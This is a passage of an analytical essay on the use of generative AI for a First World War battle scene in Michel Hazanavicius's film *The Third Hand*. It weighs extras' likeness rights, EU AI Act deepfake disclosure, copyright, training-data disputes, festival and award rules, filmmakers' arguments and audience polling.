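In the invented two-day schedule, the same forty extras appear twice in one shot. An extra who agreed to be in the attack would struggle to object to appearing twice. The schedule also includes an hour for reference photographs. If artists used the photographs to generate soldiers with the extras' faces, the film would show real people doing things they never did. A careful producer would get specific written consent for this use, limited to the one film. Without consent, an extra recognisable on screen could ask a court for damages or for the removal of the shot.

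Publishing an AI-generated image of a person without their consent has also been an offence under France's penal code since 2024, unless the image is obviously artificial or the publisher says it is AI-generated. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the image is published online. A prosecution over one face in a crowd seems very unlikely, but the rule gives producers another reason to keep signed permissions.

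The law on likeness does not apply to a generated soldier who resembles nobody. An extra can object if the production copies her face, but she has no claim if it invents a face instead of hiring her. The law therefore does not prevent most of the job losses estimated in the previous section. It may even encourage producers to invent soldiers, since they would not need to get signed consent or pay a fee.

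A model might still, by accident, produce a face close to one in its training material, and that person might recognise it. The risk is small for figures a few pixels high and much greater in a close-up.

The French film union SNTPCT (2025) called for firmer rules that would ban imitating a performer's appearance or voice without consent, except for private use or parody, and require payment whenever a performer does consent. The union probably would not have asked for this if existing agreements already settled both points. The industry's main collective agreement dates from 2012, long before AI video models, although later amendments or individual contracts may go further.

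### Would the battle count as a deepfake?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. It also requires people who use AI professionally to tell the audience when they show a deepfake.

The second duty has applied since 2 August 2026, about a month before the shoot ended. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before then, but allowed a delay only for the machine-readable marks. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay doesn't extend to people who use AI to make deepfakes. The law firm Reed Smith gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for adding marks to the output of systems already on the market. Both duties will therefore apply when the film comes out.

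The marks could eventually provide evidence of which shots involved AI. The Act covers providers outside the EU that sell their systems there (text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so the tool's country of origin doesn't matter. But compositing and repeated exports may remove a mark, and the production may have generated many of its clips before the deadline.

#### The definition

In guidelines issued on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) divides the Act's definition of a deepfake into four tests. Content made or altered by AI must:

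1. resemble something to an appreciable degree;
2. resemble something that exists;
3. resemble a person, object, place, entity or event;
4. give someone the false impression that it is authentic or truthful.

A realistic attack at Verdun would easily meet the first and third tests, since the Commission counts scenes that evoke historical events.

The second test is more debatable. If Hazanavicius invented the attack, an ordinary reading of the definition would exclude the scene because the attack never existed. The Commission reads the definition much more broadly, to include anything that "could have plausibly existed". That clearly covers a French trench in 1916, even if the trench and its soldiers are invented. The guidelines aren't binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* notes about the draft version. A court could therefore choose the narrower reading,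 but a producer would be unwise to depend on that.

The fourth test is probably the deciding one. The European Commission considers audience expectations, and people who buy a ticket for a fantasy film don't expect footage of a real battle. It thinks background scenes and special effects in ordinary film production are unlikely to mislead anyone, but that fully AI-generated actors, digital replicas and simulated performances are likely to. The result therefore depends on how the production made each shot. The table applies the guidelines to hypothetical examples, none of which is known to be in the film.

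| Hypothetical shot | Deepfake? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Real actors in front of a generated trench and sky | No | The Commission gives real actors against an AI background as an example outside the definition |
| The front from the air, with nobody visible | Probably not | It is a background scene or special effect |
| Hundreds of generated soldiers far behind the actors | Probably not | They serve as background, although the Commission doesn't discuss crowds |
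| A generated soldier who dies in close-up | Probably | He is a fully AI-generated actor |
| François Civil's face on a stunt performer | Probably | It simulates part of a performance |
| Light from a shell burst added to a real face | Probably not | The Commission gives lighting adjustments as an example of a minor change |
| A hand growing out of a man's belly | Probably not | It contradicts biology and is unlikely to mislead anyone |

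If the production mainly extended real footage, which seems the most likely method, most of the battle would need no label. A few shots with generated faces close to the camera could still require one.

#### What the film would have to disclose

Even then, the Act would require only that evidently artistic or fictional works carry an appropriate disclosure that doesn't spoil their display or enjoyment. The European Commission names films shown in a cinema or on a streaming service as examples of such works. A machine-readable mark isn't enough, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

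The guidelines don't specify the disclosure's wording or placement. The Act requires it by the time the audience is first exposed to the deepfake, so a line in the closing credits might come too late for a battle that opens the film. A sentence in the opening credits would be safer. A silent film can also easily put the sentence on a title card.

Publicity needs more care because, although the Commission accepts film trailers as artistic works, the lighter duty applies only if the audience can tell what they are watching. If Studiocanal posted ten seconds of the attack on social media without the film's title, some viewers might take it for colourised archive footage, and Studiocanal would have a much weaker case for leaving the clip unlabelled.

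The Act puts the duty on the "deployer", the person or company that uses the AI system under its own authority. For this film, that could be an effects company, Les Compagnons du Cinéma or both, and they should agree in their contract who handles the disclosure. National authorities enforce the rule in most cases, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

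The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small producer with a hypothetical turnover of €15 million would risk at most €450,000, about half the €0.9 million that eight average shooting days might have cost. Ignoring the rule to avoid one sentence in the credits would therefore make no sense.

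### Who owns a generated shot

French copyright law protects works that reflect their author's own creative choices, and the author must be human. A clip that a model generates from a short prompt may therefore have no author.

The music rights society Sacem (2025) won't register music that a system generated without human creative input, but a songwriter can still register lyrics written for that music. A composer who kept control of the artistic choices can register the music even if AI wrote the words. Sacem's policy doesn't bind film producers, but by the same reasoning, an aerial view of the front generated from a one-sentence prompt and used unchanged would have weak protection. A battle charge that Hazanavicius staged with performers, and that artists then transformed, selected and composited, would have much stronger protection.

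A few unprotected shots probably matter little to copyright in the film as a whole, because its script, acting, camerawork and editing involve more than enough human choices. The authors' contracts would normally transfer the right to exploit the film to the producer. French law also gives a separate right, which doesn't depend on originality, to whoever is responsible for first recording a sequence of images. Les Compagnons du Cinéma could probably use that right against someone who copied the aerial view out of the finished film.

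The law may become clearer. Svoboda (2026), in *CSPLA : publication du rapport sur le statut des productions de l’IA*, reports that France's copyright council, which has only an advisory role, published a report on the status of AI output on 16 July 2026. When a member of parliament asked whether a work must be partly human, the government replied in a written answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, that its priority was enforcing existing intellectual property law.

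The Assemblée nationale report goes further and proposes that authors in every cultural field should have to declare how they used AI, and should lose their copyright if they lie. The declaration would distinguish between degrees of use, so that people don't mistake a mostly human work for a generated one. This is only a recommendation for now, but such a rule would require Hazanavicius to answer many of the questions that Maraval left open.

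### Disputes over training data

A film made with AI could also face disputes over the material used to train the model. The Sénat's *L'intelligence artificielle et la création* (2025) describes AI companies as training their models on cultural works without permission. In March 2025, French publishers' and authors' groups sued Meta in Paris over its use of books. That November, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held the company responsible rather than the users who had typed simple requests.

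Both cases were against companies that develop AI. If a court found that a developer had trained a video model illegally, the developer would be the obvious target, and films already made with the model would probably stay in cinemas. Senator Laure Darcos has proposed a law that would make such cases easier to bring by presuming that AI providers had used cultural works. It also applies to AI providers, not filmmakers. Neyton said the Assemblée nationale would debate it on 19 November 2026.

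The greater danger for *The Third Hand* is that a model could reproduce a recognisable image from an earlier war film. The owner could then sue the producers and distributors, even if nobody on the team had ever seen the original, and a court could order them to pay damages and cut the shot. Copying can also be a criminal offence in France. The union SNTPCT wanted directors and other creative staff to be reminded that they must guarantee producers a film free of unlawful borrowing.

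Distributors usually ask for a similar guarantee before they buy a film, so Goodfellas may have to answer detailed questions from buyers about which tools the production used and on what terms. Records of the models, reference images and rejected attempts would make those questions much easier to answer.

### Cannes

Jordan Ruimy of World of Reel guesses that Cannes might keep the film out of competition, though he cites no one at the festival. He thinks Cannes is still fond of Hazanavicius, but also that the film might go to another festival.

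The public statements from Cannes neither support nor contradict the guess. In the Cannes Film Festival's *Thierry Frémaux reflects on the 79th edition in an interview with Variety* (2026), Frémaux, the festival's director, discussed how he chooses films but didn't link his choices to AI. He said the main intention for the 80th edition, in 2027, was "inviting all those who have made the Festival's history". That should favour a regular like Hazanavicius, though he could be invited without getting a place in competition.

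Places in the Cannes competition are scarce for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Frémaux, the competition can have no more than 22 films. In 2026, 11 of the 22 directors were competing for the first time and five for the second, which left six places for directors who had competed at least twice before. Four of the 22 films were French, which Frémaux described as usual. Hazanavicius has competed four times, with *The Artist*, *The Search*, *Redoubtable* and *The Most Precious of Cargoes*. If Cannes put his new film out of competition, outsiders couldn't tell whether AI was the reason unless the festival explained its decision.

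Arthur Harari's *The Unknown* also weakens the guess. It was in competition in 2026 even though it used a deepfake tool for one scene, Léa Seydoux's kiss, and Frémaux mentioned Harari among the French selections that had paid off. But Harari discussed the tool publicly only in November, so the selectors may not have known about it in the spring. They will know about the AI in *The Third Hand*, because Maraval has discussed it publicly.

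Cannes can set conditions on AI in each edition's regulations, and the 2027 regulations apply to this film. The selectors can also reject the film without finding a breach.

### The Césars and the Oscars

A film released in 2027 would normally compete in early 2028 for the Oscars and the César awards, France's main film prizes. The rules for those ceremonies will therefore matter more than those in force during the shoot.

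In April 2025, the American academy that awards the Oscars said that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. Under that approach, *The Third Hand* would be eligible, though members who disliked the generated soldiers could choose not to vote for it.

The academy revises its rules every year and could make them stricter. A requirement for human actors and writers should cause this film little difficulty. A duty to declare AI use would matter more, because the production might have to describe in detail how it made the battle. The César academy could ask for the same information. In both competitions, who did the work would matter most for a visual effects award, because voters would have to decide how much of the battle to credit to the artists. Organisers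 could disqualify a film if its entry concealed something the rules required it to declare.

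## The arguments for and against the choice

Hazanavicius hasn't publicly defended using AI for the battle, and Maraval did so in only a few sentences. But filmmakers argued about similar decisions all through 2026, and many of their arguments apply to this film, some much better than others.

### Was there another way to film it?

Maraval argues that the market leaves an ambitious director little choice. AV Club's counterexample is the hand inside a man's abdomen in David Cronenberg's *Videodrome* (1983). That is a better precedent for the third hand than for the battle.

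A few people can build one false belly and adjust it until it looks right in close-up, but doubling the number of soldiers also doubles the number of people to hire, dress and feed. The budget of *Videodrome* also wasn't far below that of *The Third Hand*. It cost about six million Canadian dollars, or very roughly €12 million in today's money.

Orson Welles's *Chimes at Midnight* (1965) would have been a better example of how a director can fake a crowd without software. Welles had fewer than 200 extras for a medieval battle, but he cut the footage into such short fragments that the extras pass for two armies. He reportedly spent about ten days filming the battle and six weeks editing it, so the technique reduced the number of extras he needed but saved hardly any time.

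Hazanavicius could also have hidden the army in smoke or darkness, or kept the camera on one frightened face. Either option would have been cheap but would have changed the opening.

Mathieu Kassovitz, who directed *La Haine*, has a stronger claim to need AI. He is adapting a French comic about the Nazi occupation with animal characters, and he wants realistic rabbits fighting wolves in a realistic forest. Effects companies in France and the United States quoted him $50 million to $60 million, according to *Mathieu Kassovitz tells filmmakers* (Pennington, 2026). Kassovitz considered that too great a risk for a children's film about war, and says AI has since cut the budget by almost two thirds.

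Those quotes came from companies that would have done the work, so they are better evidence than Maraval's figure of ten days. Kassovitz also has no cheap physical alternative, because he can't film real rabbits as soldiers. Hazanavicius needed human soldiers, who can be filmed with many older methods.

The older ways include digital effects, and Alberto Barbera, the director of the Venice film festival, writes in *Introduction by Alberto Barbera* (2026) that filmmakers have so far used AI largely as a cheaper substitute for them. If that describes *The Third Hand*, Maraval's argument weakens from "no other way" to "no other way at this price", which is still a serious argument on a tight budget. Angelo (2026), in *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood at the other film festival*, reports that Mike Bennion, a finalist in an AI film competition, said the makers of a Hollywood film that was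 short of cash had asked him whether AI could fill the gap more cheaply. Bennion wouldn't name the film, so his account is hard to check.

Maggie Gyllenhaal raised a different objection to the market argument at a symposium on AI during the Venice festival in September 2026. She asked who would pay $10 million "to do it the old way" if someone could make a good enough film for $4 million, and answered "Nobody" (Screen Daily, 2026). In her view, directors who give in to the market also make it harder for the next director to refuse.

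### Who is the author of a generated army?

Kassovitz defends AI as a tool for people with taste. "What matters is authorship," he told Pennington, and the only limit is what he can recognise as good. He gives the software his own ideas and expects something like what a human team would produce.

The argument that choosing among AI-generated shots is a form of authorship has considerable merit, because directors have always worked largely by choosing. David Fincher films a scene dozens of times and uses a few seconds of one take, and he is still considered the author of the result. Someone who picks one AI-generated shot of a charge out of thirty is doing something similar.

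Gyllenhaal objects that the choosing comes too late. She told the symposium that she finds "the life inside the work" through her actors, cinematographer, production designer and gaffer (the head of the lighting crew). Each of Fincher's takes also involves a person responding to what he said about the last one. *R-AI-ging Bull* (Mouriquand, 2026) quotes Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of the horror film *Backrooms*, as saying that using generative AI "defeats the purpose entirely for me".

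In a battle scene, this applies more to an actor like François Civil than to an extra among hundreds of soldiers. Civil may well do something in the mud that nobody planned, and it could become the best moment in the sequence. An assistant director tells the extra where to run, and the director may never speak to him. Few viewers felt that Peter Jackson's simulated armies made him any less the author of *The Lord of the Rings*. At Cannes in May 2026, Jackson said of AI, "To me, it's just a special effect" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

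Real crowds do things that nobody asked for. A man slips, the man behind grabs his pack, and the camera operator swings round to film it. Video models also produce surprises, but these come from patterns in earlier footage, so a generated trench attack will probably look like the trench attacks in other films. A director with taste can reject the clichés, but must then generate more clips or give the model something better to work from.

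Kassovitz seems to know this. He said it is easy to get an astonishing image but difficult to control the result, for example to make a character move left every time it is told to. His designers have spent about two years developing characters, costumes and settings for the AI to build on. He also said cinema is never one person's work, which brings him closer to Gyllenhaal than his remarks about taste suggest.

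Kassovitz's complaint about digital effects weakens his own case for AI. He said he had lost some of his love for cinema because effects are now everywhere, and he can no longer tell whether the snow or the car on screen is real. "It kills emotion," he said. He thinks AI is different because it gives us "recreated reality", but he didn't explain why AI-generated snow should move anyone more than snow made with older digital effects.

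Some directors reject AI altogether. *Guillermo del Toro flingue l'IA au cinéma et recadre Hollywood* (Allard, 2026) reports that del Toro called it "natural stupidity" on the occasion of a British Film Institute award. Steven Spielberg's position is more useful for judging a single scene. Mouriquand quotes him as accepting AI as one tool among many, provided it doesn't have the "final word on anything creative". The battle meets that condition if Hazanavicius decided where the shells land, who falls and what the hero sees, but not if he gave a model a general description and kept whatever looked impressive.

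### Scorsese's storyboards

People can object strongly to AI even when none of its images reach the screen, as Martin Scorsese's case shows. In early June 2026 he became an adviser to the German company Black Forest Labs, which makes the image generator FLUX. He had used it for storyboards, the sketches that show a crew how the director imagines each shot. Scorsese said he had drawn his own for 70 years, and that the tool let him share his ideas faster "without sacrificing quality or craft".

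Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on several Marvel films, accused Scorsese of throwing every storyboard artist he had worked with "under the bus". The following week the Art Directors Guild called his endorsement "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema", according to TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026). The guild represents almost 3,000 storyboard artists, illustrators, set designers and others. Piwoński's *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (2026), citing the gossip column Page Six, reports that Scorsese's team telephoned the guild's president, Dina Lipton, to smooth things over, but that a planned second conversation never took place.

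The objections to Scorsese's use of AI for storyboards concerned artists' livelihoods and the work used to train the software. They did not concern visual flaws such as melting faces or weightless explosions, because audiences never see storyboards. The director Boots Riley added that AI was unnecessary for storyboarding. AV Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal* reports that he posted his own stick-figure storyboards, which he said were good enough to show a crew what he wanted. Scorsese's defenders replied that he was only explaining his ideas to colleagues more quickly, and that those colleagues would still make the film.

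That defence is harder to use for Hazanavicius. Scorsese's images are instructions for a shoot, while Maraval described AI as a way of doing less shooting. But Scorsese endorsed a company's product, which probably explains some of the anger, and Hazanavicius is not known to have endorsed anything.

Scorsese also said in the company's video that AI could save time and mean "less wear and tear on the crew". That fits the least objectionable reading of Maraval's claim, in which AI only helped to plan the battle and no generated soldier appears on screen. But planning alone is unlikely to cut ten days to two, because the crew would still have to reset between takes.

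### Learning from other people's work

The Art Directors Guild mainly objects that AI companies probably trained their models on copyrighted work taken from the internet "without consent, credit, compensation or transparency". Ortiz thinks the models that threaten storyboard artists' jobs were probably trained on those artists' drawings, so the artists would be losing work to a product they unknowingly helped build. The same could be true of the painters, costume designers and effects artists who worked on earlier war films.

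Kassovitz isn't impressed by proposals to pay filmmakers for such training. "In *La Haine* I stole shots from Scorsese who stole from Kurosawa," he said, adding that Kurosawa had stolen from Eisenstein. One of the shots Kassovitz took from Scorsese shows Robert De Niro posing with a gun in front of a mirror in *Taxi Driver*. In *La Haine*, Vincent Cassel does the same, using his fingers as the gun.

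The comparison with artistic borrowing is a good reply to anyone who thinks artists should create from nothing. A young director can watch a thousand war films, paying only for the tickets, and use what they learn throughout their career. But Kassovitz restaged the mirror scene with his own actor and crew, and many viewers could recognise the source. A company training a video model copies entire works, then sells a service that may compete with the people who made them. Viewers of a generated trench scene can't tell which films the model was trained on, so they don't know whom to credit.

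Kassovitz said that "theft is theft with or without AI", that he would sue people who did something stupid with *La Haine*, and that he would happily give permission to people who asked. Much of what the guild wants is for people to ask first. The disagreement is about whether training a model is a use that needs permission and payment, or just watching on a very large scale. The courts haven't settled that, and a legal answer might not satisfy either side.

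As far as anyone knows, Hazanavicius didn't train the model, so at most he was its customer. His responsibility depends on which tools were available and what he knew about them. A production can look for a model trained on licensed material, like the one used in Gyllenhaal's abandoned Marilyn Monroe test. If *The Third Hand* used such a model, most of this objection disappears. If it used an ordinary commercial model, the objection has some force, though one customer's share of the blame is small. Hazanavicius's own films may well be in the training data, and he can't forgive that on behalf of the crews who worked on them, only for himself.

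At the Venice symposium, which Finch & Partners organised with the talent agency CAA, several speakers worried about who would benefit from AI, since a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI, dominate the technology. George Clooney predicted that AI would replace crew members and effects supervisors as well as actors, and other speakers expected heavy job losses, from art departments to visual effects. Some speakers thought AI could help young filmmakers who lack money and equipment, but that argument hardly applies to Hazanavicius, who has an Oscar and raised €14.2 million.

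### Pictures of a real war

Men died at Verdun, so it is reasonable to ask whether generated pictures of the battle mislead people about it. Clooney raised a similar worry in Venice. He described an AI video of himself and Barack Obama saying "insane things", then asked how anyone would recognise a fake video of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear strike.

A film sold openly as a fantasy is very different from that. Filmmakers have also been faking war for about as long as they have been filming it. In 1898, two Americans staged a naval battle of the Spanish–American War with cut-out ships in a tub of water. The British documentary *The Battle of the Somme* reached cinemas in 1916, while the battle was still going on. Historians think its cameraman staged the famous shots of men climbing out of a trench, filming them at a training ground behind the lines.

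Later documentaries reused the staged Somme shots for decades as pictures of a real attack, so a staged image can shape what people think a war looked like long after they have forgotten where it came from. People could also mistake a clip of Hazanavicius's battle for real footage, but the same is true of a clip filmed with extras in a real trench. AI makes the problem worse mainly because anyone can now produce such images cheaply, and one film adds very little to the supply.

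Accuracy is a better reason for concern. When the battle of Verdun began in February 1916, most German soldiers still wore spiked leather helmets, and the steel helmet familiar from films was only just arriving. A costume designer would probably check this before hiring two hundred helmets. A video model is likely to reproduce whatever was most common in its training footage, and perhaps nobody will look closely at the hundreds of men in the background. Barbera describes cinema as a window through which people understand history. But conventional war films also contain many wrong uniforms, and a careful effects team can correct a generated helmet more cheaply than a costume department can replace a real one.

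The argument that AI images can confuse viewers about history is much stronger for recent events. *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute docudrama about civilian resistance in Iran, consists of AI-generated images. When people objected to its place at the Tribeca festival in June 2026, the festival's co-founder Jane Rosenthal said nobody would have complained about a song or a poem on the subject. But viewers can mistake AI-generated images for real footage, and Iranians are still arguing over what happened and who was responsible. Rosenthal also said that AI was the only way the director, Ash Koosha, could tell the story in two months. Hazanavicius didn't need to work that quickly, but he is also much less likely to confuse anyone, because historians have studied the battle in his film for a century.

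### How audiences judge AI

Most people seem willing to accept AI visual effects, at least when polled. The table gives four answers from *AI and Filmmaking poll results*, a survey of American adults in October 2025 with a margin of error of four percentage points.

| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% | 22% |
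| Generating all pictures and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| A whole film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | 19% |

*AI and Filmmaking poll results* (2025) didn't include a battle scene, so people could put Hazanavicius's in the first row or somewhere between the first and the third. They might accept "visual effects" more readily than "generated soldiers instead of extras". In a discussion of AI in post-production, Duke University cites a YouGov poll as evidence that acceptance falls sharply when AI replaces actors and other creative workers.

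Polls record what people say about AI in general, but Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal?*, tested whether people judged film pitches differently when AI was involved. In a randomised experiment with 500 participants, they found no discernible bias against AI-generated synopses, even when AI had also chosen the director and cast. If half the participants judged each kind of pitch, an experiment of that size would usually detect a difference of a quarter of the typical spread in ratings, but it could miss a smaller one. The participants also judged only descriptions of films, and people may be less accepting of AI-generated images.

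*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. It also cites earlier research in which people lowered their ratings of a work after learning that AI had made it. People may like pictures more because they think a person made them, or they may assume that anything good must be human-made. If the second explanation is right, viewers who enjoy the battle in *The Third Hand* will credit the crew and those who dislike it will blame the software, regardless of what each contributed.

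Audience reaction also depends on when the use of AI becomes known. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used an AI tool from Runway to help cut figures out of their backgrounds, and hardly anyone objected. Duke University suggests this may be because the film came out in March 2022, before most people had heard of generative AI. In June 2026, by contrast, spectators at the Annecy animation festival disrupted the premiere of Hisko Hulsing's short *Danse Macabre* over its use of AI, although a single specialised tool had accounted for only 5% of the production process, according to Le Film français' *Annecy 2026* (2026). Annecy attracts many professional animators, whose jobs are at stake, so an ordinary cinema audience would probably react more calmly.

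The protest also suggests that Hazanavicius can't defend his choice just by saying he used AI for only one scene. An artist interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small study of social media users, complained that a general AI label can overshadow a person's other contributions. But viewers in the same study were more accepting when AI had helped people with limited resources make a film, and when they could see human effort in it. So far the public has heard only how many days the software saved on *The Third Hand*. An account of what the crew filmed and what the artists did afterwards would probably win over more of these viewers than Maraval's comparison of ten days with two.
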